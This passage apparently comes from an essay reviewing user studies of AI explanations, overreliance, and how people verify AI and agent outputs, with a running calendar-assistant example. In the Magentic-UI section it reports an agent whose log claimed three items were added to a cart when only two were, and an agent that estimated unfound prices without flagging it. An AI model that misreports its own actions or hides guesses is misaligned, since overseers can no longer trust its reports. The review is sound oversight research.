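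Explanations didn't reliably improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. For the book reviews, explanations seemed to help even when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews by themselves, and may have learned to rely on it less.

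### Whether explanations supply what users lack

Users often lack information. CALO's users, for example, asked for more transparency. But the experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests that a confidence score can be as useful as an explanation for deciding whether to accept an answer.

An explanation may also contain the wrong kind of information. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a language model's explanation normally gives reasons why its answer is correct, which may have little to do with why the model gave that answer. A model can give equally fluent reasons for a wrong answer.

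People don't seem to notice the difference. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people with a high school education difficult science and maths problems that few of them could solve. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and judged whether each was right. Some also saw the model's chain of thought, while others saw a different model's argument for the answer, written afterwards.

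In 56.5% of cases, people said the chain of thought helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said the same of the argument written afterwards in 83% of cases, although a different model wrote it. The chain of thought came from the model that answered, though it may not faithfully describe how that model reached its answer.

People judged answers less accurately when they found the chain of thought helpful. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct.

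### Whether people can tell right outputs from wrong ones

Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations make trust more accurate. They asked 308 people yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw eight responses from an invented chatbot called Theta, half of them wrong. Some responses included an explanation, some had links to sources, and some had both.

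| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers used only questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so Theta's mistakes often matched what people already believed.

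Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right. Decisions became more accurate overall, but probably because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

In the same experiment, the AI combined one assessment based on photos of a car with another based on the car's specifications. People followed its advice more often when they could see that the two assessments agreed. Agreement didn't make the advice more reliable, though, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

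### Flawed chains of thought

People can use an explanation to catch a mistake only if they notice a flaw in the explanation. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which flaws people notice by planting errors in a model's chains of thought about moral questions (*Critical or Compliant?*). Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short scenario, the model's reasoning and its verdict. They then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the model to make similar judgements.

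| Reasoning | Reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers can find contradictions and invented details in the text, but to notice a missing step they have to realise what the text should have included. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in ordinary output. When Park and colleagues had another model check reasoning chains from six current systems, it found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of them.

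The calendar assistant's explanation would have this flaw if it didn't mention that the sender mattered, and nothing in it would look wrong to the user.

The results give the argument some support, because people who noticed a planted error trusted the system much less than those who missed it (1.99 against 3.12). Those who missed it trusted the system about as much as people shown reasoning without a planted error. So trust can depend on the quality of the reasoning, if people notice the flaws. People reported errors more often when the reasoning used words like "perhaps" (50.4% of the time) than when it used words like "definitely" (40.5%), but their trust hardly changed.

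Trust and agreement with the verdict had a correlation of 0.82. This may mean that people who like a conclusion don't examine the reasoning, but it could also mean that people who find an error then reject the conclusion. The researchers asked directly whether there was an error, which a calendar assistant is unlikely to do, so people probably noticed more than they would in ordinary use.

### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

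Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied a situation much closer to the calendar user's. They asked 752 people to predict which job candidates a company would hire. A formula determined the true outcomes from ratings for education, experience and personality fit, and gave personality fit the most weight. The AI did not have the personality fit rating.

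For the first 20 candidates, participants saw the same two ratings as the AI. For the next 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI couldn't see it. For each candidate, participants made their own prediction, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final prediction. One group saw only the recommendation, a second saw it with brief reasoning, and a third saw it with longer reasoning.

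When people had the same information as the AI, longer reasoning raised their agreement with it from 88.7% to 90.7%. Agreeing more often was sensible because the researchers had designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people at this stage.

When people also knew the candidates' personality fit, longer reasoning raised their agreement with the AI from 77.3% to 81.7%, so they disagreed about a fifth less often. This second rise matters more than the first because people now had better information than the AI, and could use it only by disagreeing. The reasoning couldn't have included anything about personality fit, but it still made people more likely to follow the AI.

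Their extra knowledge also seemed to help them less. It raised accuracy between the two stages by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but by 15.0 points with longer reasoning. Part of that gap may be because reasoning had made people slightly more accurate in the first stage, which left less room for improvement in the second. This doesn't affect the rise in agreement, which compares people at the same stage.

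Two common remedies didn't prevent the effect: people knew exactly what the AI was missing, and they had committed to an answer before they saw its recommendation. Shortening the reasoning also made little difference. Brief reasoning still raised second-stage agreement to 81.3%.

The calendar user has the same kind of knowledge. She knows that she declined those morning meetings because of physiotherapy, which has since ended, but the assistant has only a record that she declined 9 of 12. A plausible explanation based on her habits might persuade her to approve another refusal. She is probably less likely to ignore her own appointments than participants were to ignore a rating on a made-up application, so the effect on her could be smaller. It could also be larger when she is tired and has 30 replies to approve.

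### How trust changes over an hour

Most of these experiments measure reactions to individual answers from a system that doesn't change. A user's trust in a learning system may become inaccurate as the system changes, so the user has to keep adjusting it. In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) studied 15 people using a program that learned to label passages of an interview. During sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, the researchers asked participants several times how much they trusted the program. Some participants saw which words and punctuation had led to each label, and the others saw only the labels.

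Holliday and colleagues describe two typical participants from each group. Trust fell in those who saw no explanations, while in those who saw them it rose until about the middle of the task and then returned to its starting level. Overall trust didn't differ reliably between the groups, and a single measurement at the end could have missed the pattern.

When people gave their reasons, those who saw explanations talked about how well the program was doing. One thought it was improving until "it all started to go a little bit wrong". Those who saw no explanations talked about not understanding the program, and one complained, "I don't know how it's doing it".

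This is some of the best support for the last step of the argument. Trust is more likely to follow reliability if people base it on the program's performance than on a general feeling of confusion. But Holliday and colleagues didn't compare trust with the program's accuracy at each point, so we can't tell whether the rise or the fall in trust was justified. The study also had only 15 participants, so the pattern might not replicate.

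### Evidence compared with explanations

Participants in most of these experiments had little to check an explanation against. Warren and colleagues showed 208 people eight claims, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, each with an AI's verdict and how certain the AI was, and let everyone open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got neither.

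In early trials, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, but people read the documents and ignored the AI. So the researchers instead asked them to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, with five minutes for each claim.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
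| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Explanations didn't reliably change how often people used wrong verdicts. Sun reports a separate test of this result in a thesis that includes a later version of the study, and the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.307). But the explanations led people to open fewer documents. Many apparently treated an explanation as a summary of the evidence, which saves time if the summary is accurate.

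People said they used the evidence for 68% of their decisions, more often than any other information. Some compared it with the explanation, and one wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." The explanations may have done less harm than in other experiments because people could check them against the evidence. They quoted particular passages, which people could open with one click.

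The study can't show that evidence reduces overreliance, however, because every group had it. Sun adds that people agreed with the AI in 50% of cases when they used the evidence and 64% when they didn't. But those figures combine right and wrong verdicts, and people may have turned to the evidence when they already had doubts. The experiment with Theta is better support, because the researchers randomly chose which answers came with sources.

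People who trusted the AI more used the evidence less. This is a reasonable way to save effort if their trust is accurate, but inaccurate trust would be hard to correct, because the people who most need to check the evidence are the least likely to do so. The relationship between trust and use of the AI's verdicts is less clear. Warren and colleagues report a positive correlation across all participants but a negative one within each of the three groups. Since the groups had almost the same average trust, one of these results is probably an error.

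### What did reduce overreliance

In a few experiments, something in the answer or shown beside it made people less likely to accept wrong answers. In one experiment, adding sources to Theta's wrong answers lowered agreement from 78.2% to 68.2%. Most people never clicked on a source. People rejected 37% of the wrong answers when they clicked, and 24% when sources were available but they didn't click. The sources were real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which citations increased trust even when they barely supported the answer.

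People also agreed with Theta's wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70% of the time, compared with 83% when it didn't). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to do this. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. With no explanation, people agreed about 73% of the time, so most of the benefit came from cancelling the persuasive effect of an explanation. An interface could point out such contradictions to users.

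Palod and colleagues tried giving people arguments both for and against the AI's answer:

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Arguments on both sides produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but the figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only this format really helped people tell right from wrong. Showing the full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so overall accuracy was 60.4% with either format. Each group had only 25 people, so the fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 47% amounts to about seven judgements. The idea is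 promising but needs a larger test.

Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar, with the AI also explaining its second choice whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't reliably improve. Doubting an answer helps people only if they can find a better one or are free to wait.

A one-sided explanation contains only reasons to accept the answer, whereas a source, a visible contradiction or an argument against the answer gives the user a reason to reject it. She can often judge that reason without knowing the answer herself. For the calendar assistant, this suggests a message such as "You declined 9 of 12 morning invitations, but you accepted the last two." The second half gives her a reason to overrule the assistant, and she can check it in her calendar.

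Calibrating trust requires reducing both overreliance and misplaced distrust. *Graphionale* (2026) found that when a model's reasoning appeared as a diagram, people who enjoy effortful thinking showed a larger drop in misplaced trust but also a larger rise in misplaced distrust. A warning beside every reply would have the same problem, because the calendar user would reject more right replies along with more wrong ones.

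### Other reasons to explain

Explanations have purposes besides calibrating trust, so one can accept these results and still defend explanations. Bansal and colleagues list several, including teaching people a task, helping developers find faults and meeting legal duties. EluciDebug's explanations let people correct a mail sorter with far fewer labelled messages. The woman who was refused a phone contract needed reasons so that she could contest the decision, whether or not they made her trust in the credit agency more accurate.

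Explanations can also help people decide whether to use a system at all, for example by describing what its designers assumed. People can make this judgement once, based on how the system works in general, without having to spot each wrong output.

This is a good reason to keep explaining, but it doesn't show that explanations make trust more accurate, and each of their other purposes needs its own test. To find out whether an explanation teaches, researchers have to measure how people perform after the AI is taken away. To find out whether it helps people contest decisions, they have to check whether more wrong decisions are reversed.

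Persuasive explanations can also interfere with these purposes. A student who accepts a convincing explanation of a wrong answer learns the mistake, and a customer convinced by the reasons for a wrongful refusal is less likely to appeal.

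## Checking the system without redoing its work

An explanation can persuade the calendar user that her assistant was right when it was wrong, so she sometimes needs to check for herself. The surest way is to read the invitation, look at her calendar and decide what she would have answered, but then she has done the work she gave the assistant. CALO's users had a "trust but verify" attitude to their assistant, which is practical only if checking takes much less time and effort than the task itself.

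### Answers that are easier to check than to find

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people decide whether to accept an AI's answer only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Its main example is a maze, where the question is whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI only answers "yes", a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also highlights a path, she can check whether the path crosses a wall. She can then benefit even from an AI that makes more mistakes than she does, because she catches its mistakes and solves only those mazes herself.

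Some explanations can confirm an answer but can't refute it. If the highlighted path crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another path may still solve the maze. If the calendar assistant writes "I declined because you have the dentist at 9:30", its user can check by glancing at her calendar. If she finds no appointment, the reason is false, although she might still have wanted to decline.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and each time people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 results, and in those it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Most of the unhelpful explanations showed which features had influenced the AI. For example, knowing that an AI gave great weight to a defendant's age doesn't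 tell a judge whether the defendant will reoffend.

Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were public. The five successes also came from mazes and questions with definite answers, so the type of task may explain part of the difference.

They conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to this kind of decision. That seems right for mazes, since whether a path is valid doesn't depend on how the AI found it. But the conclusion doesn't extend to a user who wants to change what her assistant does next.

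### When people bother to check

People may not check an AI's answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a choice between doing the task alone, checking the AI's answer and accepting it unchecked. People weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

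Many explanations in earlier experiments didn't let people check the AI's answer without redoing its work. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its total by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list was about as hard as estimating the total.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five maze experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations didn't reduce overreliance, which matches most earlier research. In harder mazes they did, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more money for right ones. In the last experiment, an explanation was worth more money to people when it was easy to understand or the maze was hard.

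These results suggest that people who accept wrong answers aren't always careless, since checking may take more effort than they expect it to be worth. But anyone can see how hard a maze is and what the prize is, while an office worker may have little idea how often her assistant is wrong or how much harm its mistakes do her.

### A rule for deciding

A little arithmetic shows when a check is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the loss from an uncaught error and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the average loss is *p* × *L*. With a check, the user always pays *c*, and she still suffers the loss if the output is wrong and she misses the error, which adds *p* × (1 – *d*) × *L* on average. Checking is better when

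*c* + *p* × (1 – *d*) × *L* < *p* × *L*, which simplifies to *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that 5% of the assistant's replies are wrong, a check catches 60% of the errors, and each uncaught error takes the user 40 minutes of apologies and rescheduling to fix. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 40, or 1.2 minutes, so it is worthwhile if it takes one minute but not if it takes five. A five-minute check would be worthwhile only if more than 21% of replies were wrong, or if an uncaught error took more than 167 minutes to fix.

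Under the rule, designers have two separate aims, to reduce the effort of checking and to help users catch more errors. A shorter display may reduce the effort but cause users to miss more errors.

The benefit of 1.2 minutes per check doesn't account for false alarms. If the user also rejects 10% of the correct replies and takes 4 minutes to rewrite each one, she loses 0.95 × 0.1 × 4, or 0.38 minutes per check. The benefit then falls to 0.82 minutes, which is less than the one minute the check takes.

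Averages are also a poor guide to rare, severe harm. Most wrong replies might waste a few minutes, while one wrong refusal in a thousand loses an important client. The user can partly deal with this by applying the rule separately to different kinds of reply. If a mistake with a client loses 600 minutes, the benefit of checking is 18 minutes, so even the five-minute check is worthwhile. For some harms, such as a household robot giving someone the wrong medicine, converting the loss into minutes makes little sense, and a person may reasonably insist on a check that fails the rule.

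She also has to know *p*, which she could estimate by checking a sample of replies thoroughly. With the same uniform prior as for her refusals, finding no errors in 20 replies gives an expected error rate of 1/22, or about 4.5%. But the assistant keeps learning, so she would have to repeat the check.

Finally, a check can be useful beyond the reply in question. Deleting the stored belief about mornings to see whether the refusals stop takes a lot of work if the user only wants to check one refusal, but if the belief is wrong, deleting it also prevents later refusals based on it.

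### Long traces

Checking is harder when an agent has taken dozens of steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser. Its trace contains the plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

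In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could step in at any time. Even so, many of the final results were wrong:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the aquarium task, the agent's most common fault was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it. This happened to six people. Three of them noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two people noticed.

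Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked at it only if the final answer seemed odd. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, which "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. The cost-benefit account would lead us to expect this when checking further means reading pages of text.

The one failure in the pizza task differed in that the log itself was wrong. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. The participant could have found the error in a few seconds by opening the cart, but not by reading the log more carefully.

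A trace is the system's own account of what it did, so it can't show whether that account is true. Designers can make it easier to check by linking each claimed result to where it should be.

Some disagreements about results weren't simply errors. One person got five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was "probably good enough". Others changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw the options. An automatic checker that held the agent to the original request would have misjudged which results were acceptable to these people.

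### Three shorter versions

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of a finished task. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation summary was a short written account with phrases linked to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. The full trace stayed available beside each summary.

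Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct, and could also reply that they didn't have enough information. For each design they saw two wrong answers and one right one.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

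People using the flowchart often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A good plan can still fail in one step. For example, the agent might visit the right page but misread the price, and a summary of the plan doesn't show that kind of failure.

The specification drew participants' attention to the result. They especially liked the assumptions, and one ranked the design first because it showed what the agent couldn't find. But participants took longest with this design, and they went back to the full trace more often because they couldn't tell how the separate items fitted together.

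Each design came with its own set of tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. Eight of the 12 participants had also been in the first study. The ranking is a reasonable basis for choosing what to build next, but not for concluding that the specification raises the share of errors caught by 26 percentage points over the flowchart.

### Requirements and assumptions beside the trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the specification with the trace in a single interface. Each requirement has a green tick if the agent met it, a yellow question mark if the agent found too little information, or a red cross if the agent found that the answer contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption scrolls to the passage and screenshot behind it.

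Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the original one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
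| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't find more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the original trace. When people using the new interface missed an error, they were considerably more confident in their mistake.

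With so few participants, these differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved in finding errors includes a slight slowdown, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero.

The ticks may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers made the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so if the trace falsely stated that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. This is the same problem as with the shopping cart, except that the tick makes the false claim more persuasive. A tick would be better evidence if it were based on a separate check of the cart.

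Under the decision rule, the new interface barely changes when checking is worthwhile. If 5% of answers are wrong, checking with the original trace is worthwhile only when an error would waste more than about 143 minutes, compared with about 136 minutes for the new interface. If half the agent's answers are wrong, as in this experiment, the threshold falls to about 14 minutes.

Many participants also used the browser to redo the task themselves. This may have hidden a benefit of the new interface, since people could reach the right answer without it. It also means the study didn't fully test whether people can check the system without redoing its work. Several participants said they wouldn't bother to redo the task in everyday life, so real users might catch fewer errors than the participants did.

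### The formats people prefer

Asking users which display they like, as designers often do, may not identify the one that helps them find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of presenting a language model's reasoning about arithmetic, factual and logic problems. They planted a single error in some of the reasoning and asked 50 people to find the faulty step or report that there was none.

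| Format | Favourite of | Found the faulty step | Reported an error in correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| The majority choice among several chains of reasoning | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |

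The plan was the most popular format, but people found far fewer errors with it than with plain steps. This may be because a sensible plan makes the steps beneath it look sensible too, as with the flowchart.

People's opinions had some value. They most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, and they located 90.5% of them with it. But they didn't realise how often it led them to see errors that weren't there. As the false-alarm calculation showed, that can make a check not worth doing.

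The exact percentages may be unreliable. Each format received only 50 judgements, divided between correct and faulty reasoning, so a few people account for the difference in false alarms. Each person also saw the same problem in all six formats and could have spotted an error by comparing them. The majority-choice format looks much like plain steps with an agreement score added, but the share of errors people found was 22 percentage points lower with it. This suggests that chance or the particular planted errors had a large effect.

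In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested a more elaborate display. Their program uses a second language model to divide a long chain of thought from DeepSeek-R1 into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, refining and verifying it, and settling on an answer. Users first see a one-sentence summary of each phase. They can open a phase to see its parts, and open a part to read the original text. One version arranges the phases as blocks and the other as a timeline.

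Eighteen people used both versions of ReTrace and the raw text. They described the model's strategy better with ReTrace (median score 1.5 out of 2) than with the raw text (median 1), and found the blocks less demanding. One called the raw text "a book without chapters". They didn't finish reliably faster, perhaps because opening and closing the boxes took time.

ReTrace didn't help participants judge whether the model's answer was right. They were correct in 17 of 18 cases with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy enough to solve unaided, so there was almost no room for improvement. The experiment shows that a summary with detail on demand helps people understand a chain of thought, but not that it helps them catch errors. Users who read only the summaries also take on a new risk, because the second model that writes them may describe the first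 one incorrectly.

### Checking while the agent works

An error in one step of a task may be easy to see when it happens but almost invisible in the final result. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, therefore built PISTA, an agent that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It groups smaller operations together so that it doesn't pause constantly.

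At each pause, PISTA explains the step and shows the formula, the cells it uses and the cells it fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of the 500 results. This is one of the clearest ways to reduce the work of checking, if the user can read the formula.

She can also correct a single step. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version, so she can compare the two or go back. Sabouri and colleagues added this after people in an earlier study hesitated to change anything because they couldn't predict or reverse the consequences.

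Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. They did about equally well, completing 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% with the other version. With PISTA, they or the system detected slightly more problems, 2.12 per session against 1.75. Their instructions averaged 13 words with PISTA and 28 with the other version, because PISTA let them refer to one step without restating the whole task. When they used PISTA, they also explained more fully what the agent had done.

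Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in an agent's work, and that better ways to review finished work aren't enough. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because people understood and controlled the agent better but their spreadsheets weren't clearly more accurate. One participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Checking less thoroughly would be sensible if PISTA made fewer errors, but there is little sign of that in the success rates.

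If an agent pauses so the user can check its work, the user has to be there. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running and do something else. For a calendar assistant that handles 30 invitations a day, pausing at every step would defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

### Letting the system check first

An agent can also check its own progress and call the user only when something seems wrong. In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) first measured how long people take to find faults without such help. Six people watched screen recordings of three web tasks, knowing the agent had failed at each. They needed 14 to 16 minutes in total to work out what had gone wrong, or about five minutes per task. The agent typically took one to three minutes to run a task.

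ReUseIt makes an agent practise a task and some variations of it several times. A language model turns the failures into checks, such as "after entering the number of passengers, make sure the field shows that number", and the successes into advice for recovering. In later runs, the agent takes a screenshot before or after the relevant action, and a model checks whether the condition holds. If the condition doesn't hold, the agent tries again up to three times. If it still fails, it tells the user where it got stuck, why, and what she could do.

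Combining checks, retries and recovery advice raised an agent's success rate on 15 groups of web tasks from 24% to 70%. Without the recovery advice, the rate reached only 50%, because the agent tended to repeat its mistakes. The agent used GPT-4o, an old model, so current agents probably start from a higher success rate and have less to gain.

Seven of the nine people in a study found ReUseIt's messages helpful for understanding what the agent had done or where it had failed. One said that with the checks "you don't have to watch the agent very carefully". Four of the nine had taken part in the earlier study. Liu and colleagues didn't report whether people caught more errors or found them faster.

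Automated checks make mistakes too. To score the benchmark, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge from screenshots whether each run had succeeded, and a person reviewed 45 of its verdicts. The two agreed on 78% of them. About 15% of the runs that GPT-4o counted as successes had failed. A user who hears from the agent only when a check detects a failure would not hear about failures like these.

Automated checks also make the user's own checks less useful. Suppose they catch 70% of the calendar assistant's errors, leaving 1.5% of replies wrong. The benefit of the user's own check falls from 1.2 minutes to 0.36, so even a one-minute check takes more time than it saves. The remaining errors are probably also harder to notice, which lowers the benefit further. This is a good outcome as long as the remaining errors do little harm. If some are severe, she may miss them, because she now has little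 reason to look for errors and little practice in doing so.

### Answers that show their working

When a user asks what a system has done, the answer can include enough figures for the user to check it. *Interpretability of a Service Robot* (Perera and Veloso, 2018) proposes such "checkable answers" for CoBot, a robot that carries things and escorts visitors around a university building. CoBot answers questions from its logs. When asked about its shortest task, it gives the duration of 42 seconds along with the date, the office it left at 1:41:01, an office it passed on the way and its arrival at 1:41:43.

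In another of Perera and Veloso's examples, someone asks how long the robot has spent escorting people. The answer gives a total of 2,163 seconds for 14 tasks and an average of 145.50 seconds. But 2,163 divided by 14 is 154.5, so the printed average is wrong, apparently because two digits were swapped. They don't mention the error, but it illustrates their idea in a small way, because a reader given only the average could not have noticed it.

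If the robot's log omits a task, the total, count and average will be consistent but wrong. The format therefore helps users catch mistakes in calculating or reporting an answer, but not mistakes in the log. Perera and Veloso tested how well the robot understood 133 questions, but not whether people check its answers.

The user can also check the calendar assistant's "9 of your last 12 morning invitations" in less than a minute by following the link to the 12 invitations and counting them.

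### Tested designs and proposals

The evidence for these designs varies a great deal, partly because researchers usually test several features together.

| Design | Evidence from users | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summary with detail on demand | Better understanding with ReTrace | No shown gain in catching errors |
| Links to sources | Fewer wrong answers accepted in the experiment with the invented chatbot Theta | Little evidence for long agent tasks |
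| Visible assumptions | People liked them, and some used them to find errors | Tested only together with requirements |
| Answers that show their computation | Six of 16 people used PISTA's display of formulas | CoBot's version is only a proposal |
| Approval before irreversible steps | Present in Magentic-UI | Not tested separately in these studies |
| Undo | 15 of 16 people used PISTA's branches | Tested only as part of PISTA |
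| Automated checks | Higher agent success, and messages that most users found helpful | Effect on users' own error-finding unknown |

Even without a separate test, there is a good argument for requiring the user's approval before irreversible steps. Errors there would do the most harm, so the decision rule favours a check. But the request has to show whatever might be wrong. If an agent has chosen museum tickets for the wrong day, "Pay for two tickets?" gives the user no reason to refuse, whereas "Pay for two tickets for Sunday 14 June?" might. Some participants in the Magentic-UI study also wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, not just accept or reject its action.

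Undo lowers the loss from an error, which is a different part of the rule. If the calendar user could reverse a wrong reply in five minutes instead of losing 40, the benefit of checking each reply would fall from 1.2 minutes to 0.15. She could then stop checking replies in advance and correct errors as she found them. This works only if she notices an error while she can still reverse it, and she cannot take back a refusal once her colleague has read it.

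The assistant could avoid this problem by holding each refusal for an hour and showing her a short list of those waiting, with the sender, the time and the reason. Refusals to clients could wait for her approval, and the rest could go out when the hour was up. She would still miss some errors, but she could look over the whole list in about a minute and would only need to open her calendar if something looked wrong.
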